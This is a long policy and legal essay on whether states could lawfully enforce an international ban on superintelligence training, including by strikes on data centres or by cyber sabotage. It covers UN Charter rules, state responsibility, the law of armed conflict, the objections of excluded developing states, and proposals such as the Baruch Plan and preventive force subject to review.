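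The coalition has a better argument against a state that joined and then left. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from a treaty's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. Scher and colleagues' Article XV provides otherwise by keeping former members subject to Protective Actions. A state that never joined would not have agreed to that clause.

Authorisation by the Security Council would make enforcement lawful against treaty members and non-parties alike. Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 or military action under Article 42. All UN members have agreed, in Article 25, to carry out its decisions. The target could not object that AI is a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of such matters, exempts enforcement under Chapter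 VII.

The UN Security Council has broad freedom to decide what threatens the peace. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, so it could presumably do the same with a project to build superintelligence. It has also imposed general rules on all states without requiring them to sign a treaty. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to deny support to terrorists and other private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such groups. India and Pakistan were among the governments that questioned whether the Council's fifteen members should legislate for everyone else.

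Resolution 1540 is the best legal model for a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, but it covers less than enforcers need. It concerns private groups rather than governments' own programmes, does not mention AI, and does not authorise anyone to attack a state that fails to comply. A new resolution could limit training without authorising force, and the coalition would then need a further decision before it could lawfully use force.

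Any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the Council cannot act against the United States or China, or against any state that either chooses to protect. This is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, although every member accepted the arrangement when it joined. But MIRI's plan assumes that Washington and Beijing already lead the coalition. That would leave only France, Britain and Russia to veto a resolution, so requiring the Council's approval would hinder the coalition much less than it would today. The draft does not require that approval, and lists an appeal to the Council only as one of several steps a member might try before it attacks.

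The Charter also preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Training a model is not an armed attack, so the coalition would have to stretch this right to cover a danger that has not yet appeared.

### Countermeasures and necessity

The law of state responsibility offers two more excuses. The International Law Commission, a UN body of experts, set them out in articles it completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of the articles' content as law, although the articles are not a treaty.

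A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty or freezing a government's assets, that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. A non-party that trains a large model has not broken the coalition's treaty, so the coalition would have to identify another obligation the non-party had broken before taking countermeasures. Even then, Article 50 of the Commission's articles bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. The International Court of Justice had already reached the same result in Nicaragua. It also held that only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged interference, such as El Salvador, could have taken proportionate countermeasures, so the United States could not take them on their behalf. This limit would be less of an obstacle for the coalition, because every country is a potential victim if the danger is as great as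 the enforcers believe.

The legal status of cyber sabotage is less clear. An attack that wrecks a cooling system and starts a fire can do as much damage as a small bomb, and most lawyers would call it force. An attack that quietly corrupts a training run, making the finished model useless, might fall below the threshold of force because it damages no hardware and hurts nobody. If it does, and if the target had first broken some obligation, the coalition could have a respectable argument that the attack was a lawful countermeasure. Such sabotage is probably easier to defend in law than any other way of stopping the site against its owner's will.

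The plea of necessity is more useful to the coalition because it does not require the target to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25, a state may excuse a breach of its obligations if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The classic example is from 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill oil. The British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no other government protested. But the coalition wants to bomb a working site in a foreign country rather than an abandoned ship at sea.

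The plea also fails if the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the target or of the international community as a whole, or if the state invoking it helped to create the peril. According to the Commission's commentary, that contribution has to be substantial. American companies have arguably made a substantial one by leading the race to more capable AI and selling the chips for it. A country that had never built advanced AI could make the plea more convincingly than the United States.

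The coalition would not have the last word on whether it had met these conditions. The United States had a treaty of friendship with Nicaragua that allowed each side to take measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The International Court of Justice held that a party could not be the sole judge of what was necessary under that clause. It rejected the American claim, partly because there was no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which had been much the same for four years, had become a threat in May 1985. The coalition would need better evidence than the United States had, and most of it would concern unfinished software.

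Under Article 26, no plea can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, even if a state meets every condition in Article 25. Lawyers agree that the ban on aggression is such a norm but disagree about whether every minor use of force violates it. Necessity might therefore excuse breaking a trade agreement, and conceivably some bloodless sabotage, but hardly an air raid on another country's territory.

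### The duty not to harm other countries

The enforcers' best legal reply is that sovereignty also gives the target state duties, because a state that controls its territory is responsible for what leaves it. From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The tribunal that heard the dispute held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be the source of serious injury by fumes to another state's land or people. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice stated the duty more broadly, holding that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

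This argument has some force when applied to the data centre. Once the coalition has shown the government its evidence, the government cannot plead ignorance. But the Trail tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of an injury, and the harm from superintelligence is a forecast. The International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, help the enforcers more, because the risks they cover include a low probability of disastrous harm. A 10 percent chance of human extinction would seem to qualify easily. But the articles deal with harm that activities cause through their physical consequences, which may not cover software that escapes its makers' control. The state in charge of the activity also does not need permission from the countries in danger. It only has to assess the risk, take precautions, and notify and consult those countries.

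Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. They combine it with the right to life, which in human rights law obliges a government to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

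This argument does not depend on superintelligence being likely. Druzin and colleagues stress that most of the experts who warn of extinction do not call it highly probable, and rely on the size of the harm instead. They also acknowledge that the principle's exact contours are still in dispute. Its legal status is the argument's weak point, because governments have long disagreed about whether it is binding law or good advice. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to regulate is much vaguer than a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. The non-party could license and inspect its laboratories and argue that it had done its duty. The United States and China would owe the same duty to others, including the non-party.

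Even if the non-party has clearly broken international law, the coalition could not lawfully bomb the site, because Article 2(4) prohibits force against states that break the law as well as those that obey it. Most countries have broken the law in some way, such as failing to pay debts, polluting a river or cheating on a trade agreement. They do not lose their protection against attack by doing so. The coalition could instead demand that the non-party stop, claim compensation for any harm, take the case to court if both sides accepted the court's jurisdiction, and use countermeasures that involve no force.

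The Corfu Channel case illustrates this because both sides had broken the law. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy returned without Albania's permission, swept the channel and took mines away as evidence. Britain argued that the operation had threatened neither Albania's territory nor its independence. The Court held Albania responsible for the sailors' deaths but still found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. It rejected the supposed right of intervention as a policy of force that would naturally be reserved for the most powerful states. However, it treated Albania's failure to do its duty as an extenuating circumstance and ordered no remedy against Britain beyond the finding itself. A coalition that destroyed a truly dangerous site might hope for similar leniency.

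The Nicaragua case also weakens the appeal to the right to life. The United States had complained about human rights in that case too, and the International Court of Justice replied that force could not be the appropriate way to monitor or ensure respect for them. If the duty to regulate AI is a human rights duty, as Druzin and colleagues maintain, the Court's reasoning applies directly to using force to enforce it.

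### When a data centre is a lawful target

Even if the coalition found a lawful ground for war, it would still need to show that it could lawfully attack this building. The law of armed conflict governs how states fight. It applies from the first strike and binds the victim of aggression as much as the aggressor.

Until 2026 nobody had much reason to ask how that law treats commercial data centres. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with drones and missiles against neighbouring states. On 1 March, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started severe fires. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, perhaps by a drone that landed nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites there were still disrupted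 eleven days later. On 5 March American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. One reportedly had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation.

An object is a military objective, and so open to attack, if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer the attacker a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Any other object is civilian. According to Just Security's analysis, the first condition is fairly easy to meet. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would meet it. A contract between a data centre's owner and an army would not be enough, because the army must be using that particular building or be about to use it.

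Nobody outside the governments concerned knows whether any army was using the Amazon sites. Tech Policy Press' *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* reports that Iranian state media claimed the American military relied on AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The Pentagon uses Amazon's cloud, but its rules generally keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. An attacker has to decide whether a site is civilian before it fires, and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that the site must count as civilian if the attacker lacks enough information to conclude otherwise.

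Iran's explanation may count against it, depending on the translation. Just Security quotes state television as saying that the strikes were meant "to identify" the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military, which would mean that Iran bombed them before it knew whether they were lawful targets. The Intercept (2026) reports that the strikes were meant to "highlight" that role, which suggests that Iran thought it already knew what the centres were doing.

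*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) concludes that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes and that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. Just Security's analysis is more cautious. It concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, and that there is too little public information to judge them if the sites did. The cautious view seems better, because the lack of public evidence does not show what Iran knew. Even on that view, the strikes could be lawful only if Iran had some information that the sites were in military use.

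The test for a military objective fits the case for an AI ban badly. Suppose a civilian company owns the fifty thousand chips and is using them to train a model to design drugs and run businesses, and the coalition fears the model will escape control and kill everyone. The site contributes nothing to military action, and saving the world by destroying it would not count as a military advantage. If the chips were training a targeting system for the country's army, the site would be a military objective even if the system could never threaten anyone beyond the battlefield. So a state that wants to stop its rival's army from gaining an edge has a better claim to a lawful target than one that wants to prevent human extinction, provided each is already in a lawful war.

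An enforcer could argue that any government with superintelligence would use it as a weapon, and the word "purpose" in the test does cover intended future use. On Just Security's reading, though, the military use has to be close to certain, so a guess about what a government might do with an unfinished model would not be enough. A site that had trained a military model in the past would also stop being a target on that ground once the model was running elsewhere.

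If the site did qualify as a military objective, an attack would still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians were excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Many data centres serve armies and civilians at once, and lawyers disagree about how to count the civilian part. The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as wholly military, so they do not count the loss of a bank's servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that loss should count. On either view, harm outside the building counts if it is foreseeable and physical. This includes a patient's death caused by a hospital losing its records, but generally not a customer's loss of access to her bank account.

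A site built only to train one huge model would probably support few hospitals, so an attack on it would be easier to justify than the attacks in the Gulf. But the coalition could not justify civilian harm by citing the eight billion people it hoped to save, because the law of armed conflict weighs that harm only against military advantage. The draft treaty requires its members to minimise harm to civilians but does not separately ban excessive harm, though the law of armed conflict would still bind them to that ban.

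The target's government must also take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from attack. Moffet and Travers argue that this means keeping military and civilian computing in separate buildings, just as a state should not put a munitions factory in a residential area. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that these choices about location and protection are made in peacetime. A government that ran a forbidden military project on the same machines as its hospitals would put patients in danger, but the attacker would still have a duty to count those patients when assessing civilian harm.

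## The case made by states that would be excluded

The governments that a ban would exclude want a share of the technology and a say in how it develops, and they suspect that the leading countries will use safety as a reason to deny them both. They seldom defend a right to build superintelligence, which most of them could not build and some of them also fear.

In their statements, these states often conflate three claims: a right to the benefits of AI, a right to develop it, and a right to vote on the rules. A country whose hospitals use American models at a fair price has the benefits, but it develops no AI itself and has no say in what the Americans do next.

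### China's demand for equal rights

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, China declares that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. It also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" and a stronger voice for developing countries.

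If no country may train a model above a certain size, all countries still have an equal right to train smaller ones. The Initiative is therefore compatible with a general ban, but not a selective one. China could hardly cite it against a ban that also bound the United States, provided that China had helped to write the rules.

In July 2025 China followed the Initiative with an action plan on practical matters such as computing infrastructure, open-source software and training for poorer countries. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Russia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela,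 and reports that ten founding members are African.

WAICO will be based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and they do not include stopping anyone's project. Its founders make up about 15 percent of the UN's membership, so it cannot claim to represent the world. Xi nevertheless presented it as an answer to the Global South's call, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to placing one country's security above others', according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

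Beijing does not appear to have replied officially to Jacob Stokes's 2026 report, which considered missile attacks on Chinese data centres, but the press did respond. TechRadar pointed out that the United States has itself used AI to help coordinate bombing campaigns, and asked why anyone should consider it the country best placed to hold AGI. China could condemn Stokes's proposals under its existing doctrine, since bombing a rival's laboratory to stay ahead would very directly obstruct that rival's development.

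### What India, Africa and the larger blocs ask for

India argues most directly for a right to develop. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that each nation had the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including "the development of its own models". Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected his statement along with those of ten other governments. Before India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, its Permanent Mission to the UN warned against stigmatising technologies and insisted that nobody should restrict access to them for development. Indian officials had earlier objected to restrictions under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they condemned as "nuclear apartheid".

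The leaders of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI in July 2025. They called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, with help for developing countries and respect for each state's own laws. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had objected in its 2023 Havana declaration to technological monopolies that hold poorer countries back and to dominant states using information technology to contain the development of others.

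The African Union's position on cyber operations matters more to an enforcer than its 2024 AI strategy, which is mainly about building skills, data and computing power for Africa's own development. The Union's 55 members hold that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful, whether or not it does damage. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) contrasts this with the view of most Western states, which hold that an operation violates sovereignty only if it causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with the work of government. Britain denies that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

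The disagreement affects the secret corruption of a training run, which seemed the easiest kind of enforcement to defend in law. In the African Union's view, the coalition breaks the law as soon as its hackers enter the system. The coalition might still try to excuse the intrusion as a countermeasure, but it would have to concede that the intrusion was otherwise unlawful. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward the Union's view, though he warns that states do not make it by majority vote. One reason for the shift is that the countries with the most valuable AI systems now have more to lose from intruders.

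Several African leaders base their case for inclusion on the resources their countries supply rather than on equality. AI hardware needs minerals and energy, and much of both comes from developing countries. *A Permanent Seat at the Table of Power* (Magome, 2026) reports that Botswana's president, Duma Boko, concluded that those countries must have a meaningful voice in setting standards and safeguards. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo also brought up their minerals. This is a good bargaining argument for a country with cobalt, but it doesn't help countries that have no mines.

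The excluded states disagree about the danger. At the same General Assembly session, Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any pre-emptive regulation of AI, arguing that government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. His objection applied to all governments, so a seat on the body that wrote the ban would not satisfy him.

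### What the United Nations has offered so far

General Assembly Resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024, deals almost entirely with the benefits of AI. It urges richer countries to help poorer ones acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI, and covers only non-military uses. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls. But the United States supported the resolution and kept its controls, so it evidently did not think it had promised to drop them. The resolution is a recommendation and gives no country a vote on limits to AI development.

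The Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes closer to giving every state a say. Its first session brought more than 4,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Geneva in July 2026. In Dawn's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future*, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that an experiment was under way on the world's societies "without a plan and without consent", and that most countries had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. He was objecting to the development of AI rather than a ban on it, but countries that will suffer if superintelligence goes wrong have as little control over American laboratories as over American air strikes.

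Guterres also promised to ask the General Assembly for a Global Fund for AI, to spread skills, data and affordable computing power. The Assembly's president was confident that the fund would be created but named no sum. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. It lets governments state their views but cannot make binding rules, and a coalition that feared a dangerous training run next month would not wait for the Dialogue to meet.

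### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France argued AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibilities. If the other members agreed, the Council could use the Charter's lawful route to enforcement.

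The two countries that would have to lead a coalition did not ask for that power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council to share best practices instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight for development and security. A day earlier, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that America was well ahead of China and everyone else, and that "we're going to keep it that way" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). That remark gives other countries reason to suspect that any American restriction on their AI is meant to preserve the lead.

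Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his country took calls to slow the most advanced AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His Congolese counterpart, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to making developing countries "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or recipients of standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Somalia's president had warned of "digital colonialism" at a Council debate a year earlier.

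At another Council debate on 24 November, Pakistani Ambassador Syed Haider Shah said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not become tools for blocking other countries' access, and that all states keep their right to use technology for peaceful purposes. The Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı* says he also warned against a monopoly by a few powerful countries. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that in the same speech he called for human control over nuclear weapons and for measures to restrain military AI. Pakistan thus distrusts limits on who may have the technology, even though it accepts limits on dangerous uses.

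### What a general ban with shared access would give them

A general ban could meet most of the claim to AI's benefits if its members shared computing clusters and technical help, as MIRI's draft treaty provides. Everyone would still forgo the benefits of the forbidden models, and nobody knows how large those would be. The Straits Times cites a World Bank report suggesting that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, and an International Monetary Fund estimate that it could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over the same period. If the second figure is closer, Africa would lose much less from a ban than its critics fear, especially if existing systems remain in use.

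But access is less secure than ownership. Whoever controls the clusters decides which uses to approve, and could cut off a country over its vote on an unrelated issue. Belize's prime minister warned of this kind of dependence, saying that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries relying on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. To meet the claim as a right, the treaty would have to guarantee access and let countries appeal if they were cut off.

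A country's reason for claiming a right to develop AI determines whether a general ban would satisfy it. Some governments mainly fear what another country would do with powerful AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would never use such AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would give one country an unbeatable advantage, but foreign governments may fear it anyway.

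Patell and Guest find two obstacles to a believable promise. A penalty that deters America today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. And the officials who make the promise may leave office, or change their minds when domination becomes possible. Threatening America's reputation might not help much, because a bad reputation hurts a country only if others can punish it later. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier when the adversary is unsure whether America will get such an advantage. But they think a credible promise is difficult to make if it is certain that America alone will have the new capabilities.

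A country that cannot trust the promise has a reason to want its own powerful AI. A general ban, if it works, removes that reason because America would not have powerful AI either. A selective ban strengthens it, because the country would have to rely on the promise after losing its means of protecting itself.

Other governments want to develop AI so they can run their own economies and public services without depending on foreigners. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national initiatives to build AI free of foreign control, according to an index that Kurosaki cites. A general ban with low limits would frustrate many of them. Under MIRI's proposed ceiling, a country that wanted its own equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 could not use as much computation as the Chinese original took. The ceiling would apply to China too, but China would keep its head start if models trained before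 the ban remained in use.

MIRI's council would at first include only the United States and China, so India could sign, pay its share and still have no vote on how much computation its laboratories may use. Generous access to computing time would not make up for this. When Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, spoke of "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", she was asking for a part in making the rules.

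It is less clear how large a part the excluded states should have. Kenya's president, William Ruto, complained that five nations have a permanent power on the Security Council that the other 188 lack. *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ethiopia's president, who appealed instead to Africa's population of 1.6 billion. Africa's 54 UN members would have 28 percent of the votes if each state had one, and about 20 percent if votes followed population. Africa already holds three of the Council's fifteen seats, which is also 20 percent, but none of the three is permanent or carries a veto. A new AI body that gave every region a fair number of seats but gave the United States and China a veto would reproduce the arrangement Ruto complained about.

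### Equality as an excuse

A government may talk about equality between states to protect itself. When China insists that countries have equal rights regardless of their social systems, it defends one-party rule along with the interests of small nations. A ruler who wants to use AI to watch his own citizens can call any foreign restriction colonialism. Kurosaki notes that China has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, while many analysts regard China as one of the most prolific intruders into foreign networks.

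A bad motive does not make a claim false, though. Kurosaki makes a similar point about law, citing the Nicaragua judgment to argue that a rule remains intact when a state breaks it and denies doing so. Barbados, a democracy of fewer than 300,000 people, also wants a vote, and nobody suspects it of hiding a superintelligence project. Sick people in an authoritarian country still have a claim to better medicine even if their president is a hypocrite. The suspicion has most force against the claim to develop AI, because the government would control the result.

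Another, more basic objection to that claim is that no state has a right to endanger the rest of the world. Pakistan cannot answer it by appealing to peaceful use, because if superintelligence would escape its makers' control, a system built to cure malaria would be as dangerous as one built to win a war. A government that accepted the evidence for that danger could not claim that its good intentions gave it a right to proceed.

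The excluded states can concede this and keep most of their case. A limit on dangerous development would bind the United States and China first. The danger also strengthens the excluded states' claim to a vote. Mottley argues that every state should help shape the rules because AI will affect every state, and the enforcers largely agree that every state is at risk. If an American project could kill everyone in Barbados, Barbadians have an interest in how Washington decides to regulate it, even if their country never owns a large data centre.

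States with a vote may use it to reject the ban, which is a problem for enforcers. Nigeria and Argentina might well do so today, and so might the United States, whose president has called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Enforcers will reply that humanity's survival cannot depend on winning the vote. But neither Mottley nor Dar demanded a veto. A government can help make a rule and have its say even if it loses the argument, and a two-member council would deny it that chance.

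### China's two roles

China is both an excluded state and a prospective enforcer. American controls deny it the most advanced chips, and it speaks for other countries that fear similar treatment. But under MIRI's plan, it would help decide who may own chips at all. In its 2023 Initiative, China condemns measures, including exclusive groups and pressure on supply chains, that resemble those the coalition would use against non-parties.

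China's two roles would be consistent if it joined a general ban and insisted on seats for developing countries, but not if it accepted equality with the United States and ignored other countries. So far it has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with Washington while setting up WAICO with other partners. None of these steps commits it to either course.

No US-China enforcement pact exists for other governments to comment on, but they have objected to rule by a few. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Dar's warning about gatekeeping covered any small group of countries, so it would apply to China if China joined the United States in controlling access, even though Pakistan is close to Beijing. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, and Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against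 technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Dar backed the Chinese-led initiative on AI cooperation.

Some governments are keeping their options open. Brazil helped to found WAICO in July and in September signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform with the European Union, India, Kenya, Barbados and others. That same month, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent testing of the most advanced models and for exploring an international institution to oversee them. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported it. An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out 191 members of the United Nations and nearly four-fifths of the world's people. Many of those states might welcome the two rivals' agreement to restrain themselves, but that would not amount to consent for them to restrain everyone else.

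## The case for enforcement under shared institutions

Pakistan and Barbados asked for a part in making the rules but not for a veto. A fourth group of writers builds on that difference. They argue that a coalition does not need every state's consent to stop a dangerous project, so the government in the opening case could not block action just by refusing. But they also argue that the coalition may not judge its own case. It would have to show its evidence to a body it does not control, accept a verdict afterwards, and pay if it was wrong.

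### Preventive force with a reviewer

Buchanan and Keohane give the best-developed version of this position in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), which they wrote after the invasion of Iraq and which is not about AI. They define preventive force as military action against harm that is neither under way nor imminent. They think it can sometimes be right, because waiting may mean that a great many people lose their basic rights. But they would allow it only within an institution that holds the attacker to account.

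Before attacking, a state would have to take its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an inquiry. After the attack, an impartial commission would enter the target country and compare what it found with what the attacker had claimed. The attacker would have to compensate the target if the attack proved unjustified, and the governments that had opposed the attack would have to help with the costs if it proved justified, so states would have a financial reason not to accuse or obstruct carelessly.

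A permanent member could still veto a justified attack, so Buchanan and Keohane would then let the state take its case to a coalition of democracies, subject to the same review. They hope that having a second forum would make the permanent members think harder before using the veto.

This fallback is a poor fit for an AI ban. A coalition of democracies would leave out China, without which a ban on superintelligence could hardly work, and Beijing would regard the coalition's permission to bomb a Chinese data centre as permission from China's rivals. The fallback makes more sense against a small state that hasn't joined the ban and that a permanent member is shielding for reasons unrelated to AI. Even then, a coalition that included India, Brazil and South Africa would be much harder to dismiss as a rich countries' club than one of NATO members.

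The inquiry would also be harder than it was in Iraq, where inspectors could search for weapons and report that there were none. Nobody can establish from the ruins of a data centre that an unfinished model would have become superintelligent. A commission could establish how many chips the site held, how large the training run was and whether the attacker had tried anything milder. A numerical limit on training therefore makes review much easier, because an engineer can determine whether the target exceeded it. The commission would still have to trust that the limit was set at the right level.

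Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100 chips at about $500,000, so a penalty that covered only replacing the fifty thousand chips in the opening case would be about $1.6 billion. A government that sincerely expected human extinction would pay that gladly, but so might one that only wanted to cripple a competitor. Compensation would have to cover deaths and lost business as well as hardware, and an attacker found to have acted in bad faith would have to lose something money could not easily replace, such as its vote in the institution.

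The American foreign policy scholars Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter went further in *A Duty to Prevent* (2004), arguing that states have a collective duty to keep weapons of mass destruction away from rulers who face no checks on their power at home. They modelled this duty on the responsibility to protect, the principle that outsiders should step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Force would be a last resort, and states would seek approval first from the Security Council, then from the regional organisation nearest the threat, then from another such as NATO. They could consider acting alone or in an ad hoc coalition only after trying these bodies in good faith.

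Feinstein and Slaughter choose their targets by the kind of government a country has. This criterion suits a bomb better than an AI system that its owner cannot control, since an elected government could lose control of it too. Their last step also allows a return to unilateral enforcement, because a state that expected every organisation to refuse could ask each of them quickly and then attack. Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, that state would still face the inquiry.

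### The Baruch Plan and why Moscow refused it

The United States made a bolder offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Baruch also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. Under his plan, a permanent member of the Security Council could not have used its veto to shield itself or an ally from punishment for an atomic violation.

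Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would work out the controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

The Soviet Union wanted a veto because without one it could expect to lose any vote on whether it had cheated. When the twelve-member Commission voted on Baruch's plan on 30 December, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had as much reason to object to the timetable. Foreign inspectors would have been learning about Soviet industry and territory while the United States still had its bombs, so during the transition the ban would in effect have bound other countries but not the United States. Even after giving up its bombs, the United States would have kept the knowledge of how to make more.

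Stalin also wanted a bomb, so he might well have refused a fairer plan. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet test followed four years later. Historians still argue about how sincere either side was.

Baruch's plan formally met the demand that an enforcer answer to a body it cannot block, since the United States would also have given up its veto over punishments for atomic violations. But losing a veto hurts countries with few allies most, and in 1946 the United States could count on a majority while the Soviet Union could not.

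The idea of an international owner has since returned in proposals for AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe an International Monopoly, in which states deliberately place the most advanced technology under one organisation's control. They think this would require less invasive monitoring than limiting development in every country, though it might reduce national sovereignty. By contrast, they suggest that "de-facto hegemony", in which one country's lead becomes permanent, raises more ethical concerns than any other option.

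Such a monopoly could reassure a government that fears American or Chinese domination. It would do much less to reassure anyone who fears loss of control, because a jointly owned superintelligence might escape human control as easily as a national one. Scher and colleagues reject an immediate joint project for roughly this reason, saying that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. But they list a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed ban.

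History offers little support for either idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Great powers also have not accepted monitoring as invasive as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out elsewhere. They see a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, a non-proliferation regime combined with norms for using the technology. In the nuclear case, five recognised powers kept their weapons while other countries promised not to acquire any, an arrangement that India condemned as nuclear apartheid.

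### Standards for a legitimate institution

Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 article offers a way to test such designs. Their standard has five main parts:

- Democratic states must consent to the institution, and go on consenting.
- It must not persist in serious injustice, which at a minimum means respecting the least controversial human rights.
- It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed.
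- It must have integrity, in the sense that its conduct matches its own stated procedures and goals.
- It must make reliable information available, so that outsiders can hold it to account and challenge the terms on which it is accountable.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution has a stronger claim to support the more of the three middle conditions it meets, and the more fully it meets them, but they do not set a threshold. The last condition matters most when people disagree about what the institution should do, as they do about AI. Critics need to be able to dispute who the institution answers to, because it can be open about its accounts and still answer only to its founders.

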